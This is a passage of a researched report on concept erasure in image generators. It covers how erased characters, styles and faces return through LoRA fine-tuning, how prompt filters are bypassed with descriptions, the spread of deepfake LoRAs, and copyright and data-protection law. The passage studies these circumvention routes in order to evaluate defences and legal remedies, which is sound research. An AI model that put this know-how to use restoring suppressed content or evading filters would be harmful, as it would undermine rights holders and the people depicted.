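An erasure method can resist attacks that leave the model's weights fixed and still fail when the model is retrained. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CeFlune, which compares how each linear part of the network responds to the concept's prompt and to an empty one, then retrains the parts that respond most to the concept. Across five attacks that leave the weights fixed, attackers succeeded less often on average against CeFlune than against the other methods tested. After 100 steps of LoRA training on Van Gogh images, however, the share of CeFlune's images without his style fell from 99 per cent to zero. For AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against adversarial prompts, the share fell only from 92 to 72.5 per cent.

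AdvUnlearn's better score may mean that its erasure hinders new learning. It does not show that AdvUnlearn removed more, because the training images supplied the style, and CeFlune could have removed the style thoroughly and still scored zero.

### Leaving the material out of the training data

A company could avoid most of these difficulties by training a model without the material. Such a model has no head start in learning the character, because head starts are measured against it. Retraining for a single request would cost far too much, and developers usually update existing models instead, as Suriyakumar and colleagues note. The extra cost is much lower if the company already plans to train a new model. It can collect removal requests, exclude the material from that model, and use erasure only until then.

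Finding the material is the harder part. Xiang and colleagues point out that collections gathered from the web remain difficult to filter exhaustively. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a collection contains a million pictures of a character and the company's detector finds 99 per cent of them. The remaining 10,000 are probably enough to teach the model what the character looks like. A stricter detector would catch more, but it would also discard more pictures of other characters.

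The company also has to check the components it did not train. Stable Diffusion's text encoder was trained separately on captioned pictures, so it may associate a character's name with armour, flight and the colour red even if the image network was never trained on pictures of him. If the company adds pictures made by other generators to its training data, those can also include the character.

Successfully excluding pictures from the training data guarantees that they did not influence the model, but the model may still be able to draw something like them. A generator that has learned armour, robots and comic-book heroes could closely approximate Iron Man's suit from a detailed description. Styles are probably easier to approximate, since work by a painter's teachers, contemporaries and imitators may all remain in the data.

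In Pham and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, combinations of the other nine digits could not fully make up for the missing one. A distinctive character rebuilt this way may likewise be recognisable in outline but wrong in detail.

Pan, Gao and colleagues observe in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* that malicious fine-tuning can defeat data cleaning as well as unlearning. Excluding pictures from the training data is still the better remedy for an artist who objects to their use in training. A studio that mainly wants to keep its character out of users' images may be better served by a model trained to avoid the character, though fine-tuning could remove that advantage.

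### What the tests leave open

Researchers should test a defence against attackers who know how it works. Li and colleagues report such tests for ResAlign. In their relearning experiments on meta-unlearning, Gao and colleagues used only pictures of the erased concept. DreamBooth also trains on ordinary pictures of the same general class, which protects the related abilities that meta-unlearning is designed to destroy. A hobbyist using DreamBooth might therefore weaken the defence without knowing about it.

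Small gradients may not offer much protection either, because people can train at a higher learning rate or use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the gradients. Gao and colleagues used a single learning rate. They report similar scores with Adam (25.4 per cent) and plain gradient descent (26.8 per cent), but do not make clear whether they changed the attacker's optimiser or the one in the simulation.

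Tests also need to use a realistic amount of training. Meta-unlearning's longest test lasted 300 steps, while Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth runs used 500 and took about four minutes on a consumer graphics card. A hobbyist could let the training run overnight, so a test should continue until the score stops rising. DiMUM's tests were far longer, at 10,000 and 60,000 steps, but never included a picture of the erased concept.

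A model that can no longer learn anything would pass every relearning test. Aladawi and colleagues warn that blocking too many directions impedes meaningful fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues checked that people could still personalise a model after ResAlign. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety methods, therefore assesses robustness to ordinary fine-tuning alongside safety, image quality and how well pictures match their prompts. Its fine-tuning includes adaptation to other languages and specialised subjects.

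Teaching the defended model a newly invented character as well would show whether the defense slows relearning of only the erased character or makes the model worse at learning in general. If both characters took equally long to learn, the damage would be general, and protecting the studio would leave the company's customers with a model that is harder to teach new concepts.

The results above for DiMUM, ResAlign and the blocked directions all come from the teams that developed them. Aladawi and colleagues independently repeated tests of meta-unlearning, but they developed a competing defence. Independent repetition matters because scores for the same erasure method differ widely between laboratories.

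## What happens to removed material in models already released

Nobody has publicly documented a case of resurgence in a commercial product. In the laboratory, researchers did the erasing themselves, so they knew what was missing and what the later training contained. Companies rarely publish either fact about their products. In many recorded cases, material did come back, or never left, after a company tried to remove it, but most of these cases have simpler explanations than a trace in the weights.

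A company that releases open weights gives up control of every copy. A company that hosts its model on its own computers keeps the weights and can check each prompt and picture.

### Old versions after a withdrawal

Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, shows how little withdrawing a model can achieve. Its training data came from an index of web images in which Stanford researchers found links to child abuse material. In August 2024, the company Runway removed the model from Hugging Face, a major site for sharing AI models. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

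IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that the model was then the most popular image generator on the site, with over six million downloads in a month. The model and hundreds of its derivatives were still available on Civitai, a site where people share image models.

Other users soon put copies back on Hugging Face. One archive, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, links to a file with the same digital fingerprint as Runway's original, so the two are identical. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 again had more than three million monthly downloads on the site a few months after the withdrawal. One person or program can download a file many times, so this figure doesn't show how many people used the model, but it was clearly still in use.

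Black Forest Labs, the developer of the FLUX generators, acknowledges in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that if a released model turns out to have a flaw, nobody can fully withdraw all copies of it. So if a studio persuades a developer to publish a version without the studio's character, the earlier version stays in circulation, and anyone who wants the character can use that one.

### The reception of Stable Diffusion 2.0

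Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Users found that they could also no longer get pictures in the style of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose name had been popular in prompts. Many assumed that the company had removed artists' work as well.

Stability AI did not remove artists' work from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, according to the company's founder, Emad Mostaque. He said their styles became harder to imitate because the new version encodes data differently (Fortune, 2022). The model replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, and many old prompting tricks stopped working (Willison, 2022, *29th November 2022*). Celebrities also became harder to generate. Mostaque attributed this to the encoding too, but The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*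 lists celebrity material among what Stability AI removed from the data.

An illustrator who tested the new model with his own name would have concluded that his work was gone, although the company said it was still in the training data. Nobody had tried to erase it. His name stopped working as a prompt because the text encoder had changed, so a failed prompt does not prove that the work has been removed.

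Some users protested against the release. One user quoted by Creative Bloq argued that a model "can't create something it has never seen before", while another told people not to worry, because others would soon add the missing material. The Decoder reported that Mostaque also told critics of the filtering that users could fine-tune the model on explicit content themselves.

For the filtered images, such fine-tuning would mostly teach the model new material, since Stability AI had trained it without most of them. To restore Rutkowski's style, it might only need to reconnect his name to something the model had already learned. The reports from 2022 describe what people expected and don't show how often anyone did this fine-tuning.

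Many people kept using the older model, which was still popular in 2024, almost two years after the cleaner version appeared. The material missing from the newer version doesn't fully explain this, because users had also built many derivatives of the older one.

### LoRAs on sharing sites

People can often download a LoRA for a character or face that a model draws badly. *©Plug-in Authorization for Human Copyright Protection in Text-to-Image Model* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites Civitai as a working example of a site where people train and share such add-ons.

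The best counts are of models that depict real people. Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which had been downloaded about 14.9 million times in total by the end of 2024. Eighty per cent were also tagged "LoRA". The researchers classed these models as deepfake generators, which produce realistic pictures of identifiable people, and many appeared to be intended for making sexual images without consent.

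They also went through 15,349 of the more frequently downloaded Stable Diffusion and FLUX variants by hand, using names and descriptions to judge which ones depicted real people:

| Site and model family | Variants examined | Variants depicting real people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Hugging Face, FLUX | 1,286 | 186 | 14.5% |
| Civitai, Stable Diffusion | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
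| Civitai, FLUX | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |

The Civitai rows cover only LoRAs, so the two sites are not strictly comparable. The researchers did not count fictional characters or artists' styles, and these figures can't be used as estimates for either.

Making such a file takes little effort. Many uploaders reported using as few as 20 pictures, and according to one tutorial, the process takes 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Some of the people depicted were hardly known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The underlying model had probably learned little or nothing about that person's face, so the LoRA must have supplied most of the likeness.

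These files are therefore poor evidence that generators retain erased material, and no one has reported that these people had been erased from the base models. The files still matter to anyone who requests an erasure, because erasure usually leaves the size of a model's weight matrices unchanged. Users could therefore load an existing character LoRA into an erased version of the same model without new training. How well the LoRA reproduced the character would depend on how far the erasure had moved the weights.

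### Bans and archives

When Hawkins and colleagues examined the sites' rules, Hugging Face banned content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. Civitai banned suggestive depictions of real people but did not clearly ban models that could produce them, as long as the sample pictures were acceptable. Both sites let people report models or ask for their removal. Despite its stricter rule, Hugging Face hosted almost 200 of the models in the table.

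Civitai changed its position in May 2025. Its *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image based on a real person, celebrity or private individual, even in innocent contexts. The company said its prospective payment partners required this. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, a similar site, had announced it was "temporarily" restricting models of celebrities, also under pressure from payment processors.

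Civitai gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their files. Users organised an archiving effort on the chat service Discord and moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The ban probably made most of these models harder to find, but nobody knows how many remain in private collections.

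Civitai's new rule lets people object to models of their own likeness, but it doesn't cover models that imitate an artist's style or reproduce a character such as Pikachu. Artists and owners of characters have to use the sites' copyright complaint procedures for those, one file at a time.

### Filters in hosted services

The protections OpenAI describes are filters. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) acknowledged that the company's new image generator could imitate some artists when a prompt named them. OpenAI responded by adding a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist, which did not remove the model's ability to imitate them.

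Filters have side effects, much as erasure does. In tests with prompts from outside experts, OpenAI's checks on prompts and finished pictures prevented forbidden output in 95.5 per cent of cases. When the chat model could also refuse requests, this rose to 97.1 per cent, but the system accepted only 85.6 per cent of permissible requests, down from 94.1 per cent. These overall figures don't measure how well the refusal for living artists works.

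OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a newer generator, again lists checks on prompts, uploaded images and finished pictures. OpenAI also filters personal information and explicit material out of its training data. The card does not mention concept erasure, and none of its test categories concerns copyright.

A company can also reverse a block whenever it likes by changing its policy. OpenAI used technical measures to stop its earlier DALL·E models from depicting any public figure, but with GPT-4o it decided to allow depictions of adult public figures unless they opted out.

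After Disney sent Google a legal demand in December 2025, Google's tools began to refuse requests for Disney characters, citing "concerns from third-party content providers", as TechRadar reported. Yet Haughton, in *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*, could still generate some Disney images. The block was new, and Google may have closed its gaps since. But the images show that the model could still draw at least some of the characters and that the block relied on refusing requests.

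Disney and Universal, which sued Midjourney in 2025, want the court to make it block pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Iron Man, and they point out that other providers already have tools to do this, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. In response to the suit, Midjourney said that it could not actively police its tens of millions of users and relied on notices from copyright owners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. In Britain, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025), Getty Images dropped its claim about particular outputs of Stable Diffusion after Stability AI blocked the prompts in question. That block does not affect copies of the model that people run at home.

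Blocking names is also unreliable, because a filter that looks only for "Iron Man" will miss a good description of his armour. VN.ai, a company that sells copyright checks and so has a commercial interest in finding problems, tested 15 popular generators in 2026. Every one produced a protected character at least once from prompts that did not name it, though "at least once" is a low bar. Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian account of the results, adds that ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 improved noticeably after legal demands from the studios.

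### Removal under licence

One advantage of filters over erasure is that a company can lift them for a paying partner. In the same month as its demand to Google, Disney agreed to let OpenAI use its characters in ChatGPT and the video generator Sora, according to Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation*. If OpenAI had erased those characters beforehand, it would have had to restore them.

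Zhou and colleagues propose an erasure method that allows this. To remove Picasso's style from a model with weights $w$, they first train a LoRA, $w_L$, until the model paints like Picasso even when the prompt asks only for "the painting of a building", and then subtract it. Because the subtraction also harms ordinary paintings of buildings, they train the LoRA further, in its subtracted form, on pictures of buildings in other styles. The public model is $w-w_L$. For licensed users, the provider adds the LoRA back, which restores the original model.

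Users would pay for each addition, and the provider would record its use and give the rights holder a share of the payment. The plan suits a hosted service, where the provider can keep the LoRA private. With open weights, one customer could share the file and let everyone else restore Picasso's style.

### Suppressed concepts in FLUX

Among large developers, Black Forest Labs comes closest to saying that it erases concepts. Before releasing a model, it runs several rounds of fine-tuning aimed at "suppressing certain concepts in the trained model". The targets are nonconsensual sexual images of real people and images of child abuse, not characters or styles. The company described the same procedure for an earlier model, FLUX.1 Kontext, in a model card that NVIDIA published.

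It makes sense that this comes from a company with open-weight models, because some of the protection has to be in the weights. People who download FLUX can leave out the filters, even though the licence for the most capable versions requires them. Black Forest Labs reports that the fine-tuning reduced the number of successful attempts to produce such images by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier stages of the same models. An outside firm, Cinder, ran the tests with nearly 4,000 prompts.

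Those tests did not measure whether the suppression survives fine-tuning or added LoRAs. Black Forest Labs expects the suppression to be harder to undo than in other models, but offers no measurements. Li and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning almost completely restored unsafe content that several leading erasure methods had removed, so the claim is worth testing. Suppression in FLUX.2 may last better because the company also filtered much of the material out of the training data.

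### Tracing a return to its cause

Suppose a cartoon fox reappears in a commercial generator a year after the company announced its removal. The company may have loosened a filter, replaced the model or added new pictures of the fox to its training data. Users may have found a description that the filter misses. An outsider using a hosted service sees only the picture and cannot tell whether the cause is one of these or resurgence.

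To establish resurgence, an investigator would need the erased model and the updated one, both without filters, and a record showing that the erased model failed to draw the fox on a broad set of prompts. The company would also have to show that the update's training images did not contain the fox. For a hosted service, only the company has all of this, and it has little reason to publish an unfavourable result. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that resurgence does not happen. The lack may equally reflect how seldom companies use erasure, since a product that relies on a filter has no erased concept to restore.

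Researchers could in principle test FLUX.2 independently, because its weights are open and anyone can fine-tune it and examine the result. But few could lawfully or ethically try to restore the concepts suppressed in it. Black Forest Labs could get around this by using the same procedure to suppress a harmless invented character and letting outsiders fine-tune that version on unrelated pictures.

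## What copyright and data protection law require of removal

The return of an erased concept breaches a legal duty only if someone had a right to have it removed, and nobody has that right for many of the concepts in the experiments.

### What can be owned

Copyright in a photograph covers the picture but not the thing it shows. Evox Productions, which photographs cars, is suing Stability AI, Runway and the art site DeviantArt, alleging that they trained image generators on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Erasing the concept "car" would not answer Evox's complaint, because the company has rights in its photographs but not in the look of the cars. Nobody can demand that a model stop drawing golf balls, French horns or churches either, although many of the experiments erased these concepts.

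Artistic style is also free for anyone to use. Copyright protects an illustrator's pictures, including any substantial part of them, but not the style they are painted in. Van Gogh died in 1890, so even his paintings are out of copyright. Picasso's remain protected in the European Union until the end of 2043, but this gives his estate no claim over new pictures in his style. An illustrator such as Greg Rutkowski can ask a company to erase his style but usually cannot force it to. He would have a stronger claim if the model reproduced one of his paintings, or if the company had unlawfully copied his paintings for training.

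Concept erasure suits fictional characters best, because copyright in a character extends beyond any one picture. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015) that copyright can protect a character that has both physical and conceptual qualities, stays recognisable from one appearance to the next, and is especially distinctive. The character in that case was the Batmobile. In 2022 an English court held that copyright protected Del Boy, from the sitcom *Only Fools and Horses*. A new picture of Iron Man can therefore infringe copyright even if it matches nothing in the training data.

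Even for characters, erasure does not exactly match what copyright protects. The American copyright in the first Mickey Mouse films expired at the start of 2024, but later versions of the character are still protected. Erasing "Mickey Mouse" from a generator removes the public-domain version along with the protected ones.

A trade mark is a sign that identifies the supplier of a product, and its owner can stop others from using it in trade in ways that may confuse buyers. The picture agency Getty Images partly won a trade mark claim against Stability AI because Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with imitations of Getty's watermarks. Erasing the watermark from the generator would address that complaint but not the use of Getty's photographs to train it. It would also remove the most visible clue that the model had learned from them.

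The law on a person's likeness varies most from place to place. Many American states recognise a right of publicity, which mainly covers commercial use of someone's name or face. English law has no general right of this kind, so people there rely on other rules, such as those on false endorsement, privacy and data protection.

### The High Court on Stable Diffusion

Getty's main claims concerned copyright. It dropped its complaint about training because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy". British law forbids companies to import or distribute such a copy if they know, or should know, that it is infringing. Getty read the law to mean that an article is an infringing copy if making it involved unlawful copying, even if the article never contained a copy.

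In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court judge Joanna Smith (2025) rejected this reading. She accepted that an infringing copy need not be a physical object, so downloading a model could count as importing one. Using a model hosted abroad could not, because the user never receives a copy of the model. But an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and she found that the weights of Stable Diffusion never had. She described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

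That finding depended heavily on how Getty argued its case. Getty did not claim that the model stored any of its pictures, and the court had no evidence that the model had memorised any of them. But the expert witnesses agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce near-identical copies of some training images, most likely because those images appeared many times in the training data.

One of the experts, Professor Brox, calculated that the model could not hold all its training images. The collection he used as an example takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights take up 3.44 gigabytes, which leaves less than one byte for each of more than five billion images. But this average does not show how much the model stores of a film poster that appears in the data thousands of times.

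Smith relied on *Sony v Ball* (2004), in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held a copied game. She concluded that an article "ceases to be an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy". If a later claimant proves that a generator memorised a picture, the company could answer that it has since erased the picture. The court would then have to decide whether the erasure removed the copy or only blocked the usual way of reaching it. Restoration experiments would be evidence on this question.

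If Getty's reading were right, a model would be an infringing copy because of how it was made, so erasing concepts from it later would probably make no difference. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on this issue, which she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software in general, as Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette. She refused Stability AI permission to appeal against the trade mark findings, according to *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*.

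The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, and the court had not issued a judgment by early December. The ruling will leave other questions open, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* points out, because Getty abandoned its claims about training and particular outputs during the trial.

### The Munich court on memorised lyrics

One week after the Getty judgment, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI. GEMA, which collects licence fees for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, had sued because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine songs. It did so in response to very simple prompts, such as a request for a song's refrain, and the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The court concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights and that the model itself was therefore a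 reproduction of them. According to the legal news site Conventus Law, the court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify the specific data in the model that held a lyric.

European law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of data for patterns. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court in GEMA's case against OpenAI thought this exception so clearly did not apply that it saw no need to consult the EU's Court of Justice. The Swiss firm MME (2026) reported that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

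In 2026 the same chamber ruled against Suno, a company whose model generates music, over six compositions. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still count as copies. Conventus Law reports that the court, among other things, prohibited Suno from reproducing the works in Germany "through memorisation in the model". Suno can appeal the ruling.

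The Freelance's report describes the Suno judgment as directly contradicting the one in Getty's case. The courts disagree about what a model is, but they also had different evidence. In Munich, GEMA showed the court that ChatGPT could output its members' lyrics. In London, Getty did not allege that the model held its photographs. A picture agency that could extract its own photographs with short prompts would have a much stronger case than Getty's, even before the same judge.

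The Munich court's reasoning could also help a company that erases works effectively. The court inferred that the lyrics were stored in the model from how easily simple prompts reproduced them. If a model no longer reproduced a work in response to simple prompts, a claimant would lose the main evidence and would have to prove in some other way that the model still contained the work.

### The Advocate General's opinion on Gemini

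The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on generative AI. Its first case on the subject comes from Hungary, where the publisher Like Company is suing Google because the chatbot Gemini allegedly used its news articles. In November 2026, Szpunar, one of the court's Advocates General, advised it to leave the questions about training unanswered because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He discussed those questions anyway, including the status of the trained model, but warned that some of his views on them were provisional.

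*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar considers training models on protected works generally lawful under the exception for text and data mining. The developer must have had lawful access to the works, which rules out pirate sites. Under the exception itself, rights holders can also opt out, and developers may keep their copies only for as long as the mining requires. If a generator turned out to contain a copy of a photograph, its developer might struggle to explain why the mining still required it years after training.

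A chatbot that retrieves press articles live and reuses them in its answers may infringe publishers' rights in certain circumstances, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). This Advocate General's opinion does not bind the court, but the court often follows such advice. Concept erasure does not prevent this kind of infringement, because the material comes from the web when the user makes a request. An image generator that looked up reference pictures could likewise draw a character that its weights had never contained.

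### Does a restored work prove that the model held a copy?

If a company says it has removed a studio's character from a model and the studio manages to restore it, the studio will argue that the character was still in the weights. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann (2024) provide a legal basis for this argument in *The Files are in the Computer*. They consider a work memorised if it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. They argue that such a model is a copy of the work for the purposes of copyright, and that whether it ever produces the work in normal use depends on the design of the system around it. By this definition, an erasure that only stops the character's name from working as a prompt leaves the copy in place.

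Resurgence, the return of an erased character after the model is trained on new pictures, is the best evidence the studio could offer that the model retained the character, because the new pictures cannot have supplied it. So far this evidence is stronger for faces than for characters, and probes of the models' internal features gave mixed results for characters.

The company will reply that being able to draw a character is different from storing a copy of it. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* makes this objection to the judgment against OpenAI, arguing that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" too far by treating the possibility of reconstructing a lyric as if the model held the text. Copyright law has never counted an artist's ability to draw Pikachu from memory as a copy of Pikachu, and the company could argue that learned weights are more like that ability than like a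 file.

It can also question how the studio brought the character back. A test of whether someone can reconstruct a work "from the model" has to exclude whatever the tester supplied, such as new pictures of the character or starting noise that encodes a photograph. Excluding the effect of new pictures would require a comparison with a retrained model, which most of the experiments lack.

None of this evidence would help a photographer much, because a detector score shows that a picture contains a recognisable church, not that it closely copies someone's photograph. Even fully restoring the concept "church" would not show that the model had memorised any particular picture.

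The scores are more relevant to a studio, since a new but recognisable drawing of its character can infringe copyright. But it is unclear whether weights that produce a different drawing each time contain a copy of the character. The Munich court did not face this problem because it could compare the output with definite texts. The studio can avoid the problem by suing over the pictures themselves. Whether the character remained in the model after erasure or a user taught it to the model again would then matter only for deciding who is to blame.

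American courts may settle on a more practical test. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect them to find a copy in a language model only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. If courts applied the same test to image generators, even a superficial erasure might be enough, because a work that no longer appears in response to its name is harder to extract. The studio's best answer would again be resurgence. If ordinary fine-tuning on other subjects brings the character back, the studio could argue that extraction is straightforward because it happens without anyone trying.

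### The right to erasure in data protection law

People whose faces a generator can draw may have more success under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 17 lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data on certain grounds, for example if it no longer needs the data, if they withdraw the consent on which it relied, or if it processed the data unlawfully. Exceptions include one for freedom of expression, which matters for pictures of politicians and film stars. The regulation protects only living people, so rights holders cannot use it to have fictional characters such as Pikachu removed.

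An illustrator might try to use data protection law to have a style removed. The Court of Justice reads "personal data" broadly and held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data. A model that links an illustrator's name to a recognisable drawing style arguably holds information about that person. Nobody appears to have tried this argument against an image generator.

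Article 17 applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about whether they do. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, so people have rights over a system's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter view that December in Opinion 28/2024. The Board considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the risk of someone extracting that data directly from the model and the risk of someone obtaining it through queries, deliberately or not, are both insignificant. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

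Some published erasures would fail this test if the model had open weights. Fine-tuning is surely a means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and it restored nearly all the celebrities that ESD had erased. It restored almost none of those that UCE had erased. A company could try to present that as an insignificant risk, but a regulator could also ask for a test with learned words.

Restoring a person's likeness with new photographs would be weaker evidence that the model had retained their personal data, because the user supplies that data. The Board also considers that a model built to reproduce a particular person's data can never be anonymous, such as a generator fine-tuned to imitate someone's voice. A LoRA made to depict one celebrity seems to belong in the same category.

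The GDPR does not define erasure, and authorities have not always required it to be irreversible. In 2018 the Austrian data protection authority accepted that an insurer had erased a customer's details by overwriting them with dummy data instead of deleting the record. It reasoned that nobody could restore the link to the customer without disproportionate effort, and added that reconstruction need not be impossible for all time. A company could cite this decision in defence of concept erasure, but restoring a concept with minutes of fine-tuning on a home computer would probably not count as disproportionate effort.

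Under Opinion 28/2024, authorities can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to delete the data or, where proportionate, the model itself. But if the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous and that its later use involves no personal data, the unlawful training should not affect that use. This gives such developers a strong incentive to claim that no personal data remains in the weights. Erasing a few people who complained would not be enough to make the model anonymous, because the test covers everyone in the training data.

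### Orders to destroy copies and models

American copyright law allows a court to order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies after a final judgment. The court can also order this for articles that can be used to reproduce such copies, a provision written with printing plates and film negatives in mind. An image generator could count as a copy if it has memorised a work, or as a means of making copies if it draws a protected character on request.

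The New York Times asked for such an order in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, which seeks the destruction of all GPT and other language models that incorporate its articles. In August 2024, a federal judge allowed several artists suing Stability AI to pursue their claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of their work, but left the question of whether it does for later. One of the artists is Kelly McKernan, whose style Gao and colleagues erased in their experiments on meta-unlearning.

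Courts have discretion over whether to order destruction. Destroying a generator because of one character would also end its many lawful uses, so a defendant would probably offer concept erasure as the "other reasonable disposition". The studio could object that the model may generate the character again. A judge might then accept erasure for a hosted model, where the company can test every update, but refuse it for a model with open weights.

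The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than the copyright courts. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app, over its use of face recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete both the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required the deletion of algorithms developed from customers' images.

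These orders required the companies to delete the models because of the data used to make them, regardless of what the models still contained, much as Getty argues that a model is an infringing copy because of how it was made. Concept erasure could not satisfy such an order, no matter how well it worked. But both cases ended in settlements, and neither concerned an image generator.

### Whether erasure counts as compliance

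No court or regulator appears to have decided whether concept erasure satisfies a legal duty to remove something. The nearest example is Stability AI's block on the prompts that had produced the pictures Getty complained about. Smith, the judge, recorded Getty's acknowledgement that the block had "substantially achieved" what it wanted from that part of its claim, and so did not have to rule on whether a filter was enough.

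Data protection authorities have commented on techniques similar to concept erasure but have not approved any of them. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 lists attempts to remove or suppress personal data after training among the measures that can reduce the impact on people's rights. Such measures count in a company's favour when an authority weighs the company's interests against those of the people concerned. The Board did not say that they satisfy an erasure request under Article 17 of the GDPR.

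In guidance published in 2025, the French authority, the CNIL, suggested that if retraining would be disproportionate, a developer may be able to respond to such requests with other measures, such as output filters, as long as they are effective and people cannot get around them. The same condition would presumably apply to concept erasure. A company running a hosted service might meet it by combining erasure with a filter, but a company releasing open weights would have to show that the erasure holds without the filter.

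If the Suno judgment's prohibition on memorising the six compositions stands, Suno will have to withdraw the model from Germany, retrain it without them or edit it to remove them. German courts can impose a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of such a prohibition. If Suno edited the model and GEMA complained that it still contained the songs, the Munich court would have to decide what proof of removal it accepts.

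## Who controls the return of erased material

If an erased character returns against its owner's wishes, someone has to be held responsible. If the owner has licensed its return, the company that runs the image generator must be able to restore the character for paying customers and remove it again when the licence ends.

### Developer or user

Suppose a studio asks a developer to erase its cartoon fox from a model with open weights. The developer does so, finds no sign of the fox in its test images and publishes the edited model. A hobbyist then fine-tunes the model on her own drawings of a badger, an otter and a raccoon. When she prompts it for a fox reading a newspaper, it draws the studio's fox, including the emblem on its back, and she posts the picture online.

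Suriyakumar and colleagues present this kind of case as a dilemma and do not resolve it. Either the developer has a duty to erase the concept permanently, or responsibility passes to the user who reintroduces it, even by accident. Neither answer works in the case of the fox. A developer cannot make an erasure permanent in an open model, because anyone can train the model to draw the fox again. But the hobbyist could not guard against a character she didn't know the model could draw.

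A fairer rule would assign responsibility according to where the information about the fox came from. None of her drawings showed it, so it must have come from the developer's weights, and the developer should be responsible for leaving it there. If she had trained the model on stills from the studio's films, she would have supplied the fox herself. Her training images are the simplest evidence of the source, so she would be wise to keep them.

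The developer also knew better than the hobbyist what it had erased and how, and it could have tested the erasure by fine-tuning the model on other cartoon animals before publishing it. Since Suriyakumar and colleagues published their tests of this kind, a developer can hardly claim that the fox's return was unforeseeable. Once the model is public, however, the hobbyist alone decides what to train it on and which pictures to post.

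The hobbyist's intentions also matter, and they can change. Someone who trains the model on pictures of the fox, as Liu and Zhang did with erased objects, wants the fox back and knows where it came from. The hobbyist had no such aim when she drew her badger. But if she notices the fox and then uploads her LoRA with a promise that it brings the character back, she becomes responsible for a deliberate restoration, even though the file has not changed.

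American copyright law doesn't require intent, so she could be liable for posting the picture even if she didn't recognise the fox, though her innocence could reduce the damages. The developer's liability for what its users do depends more on its purpose. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting that infringement. The developer's erasure of the fox is good evidence that it had no such aim. But if a court found that the weights contained a copy of the fox, the developer would be liable for distributing that copy, regardless of what the hobbyist did.

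### Licence terms against restoration

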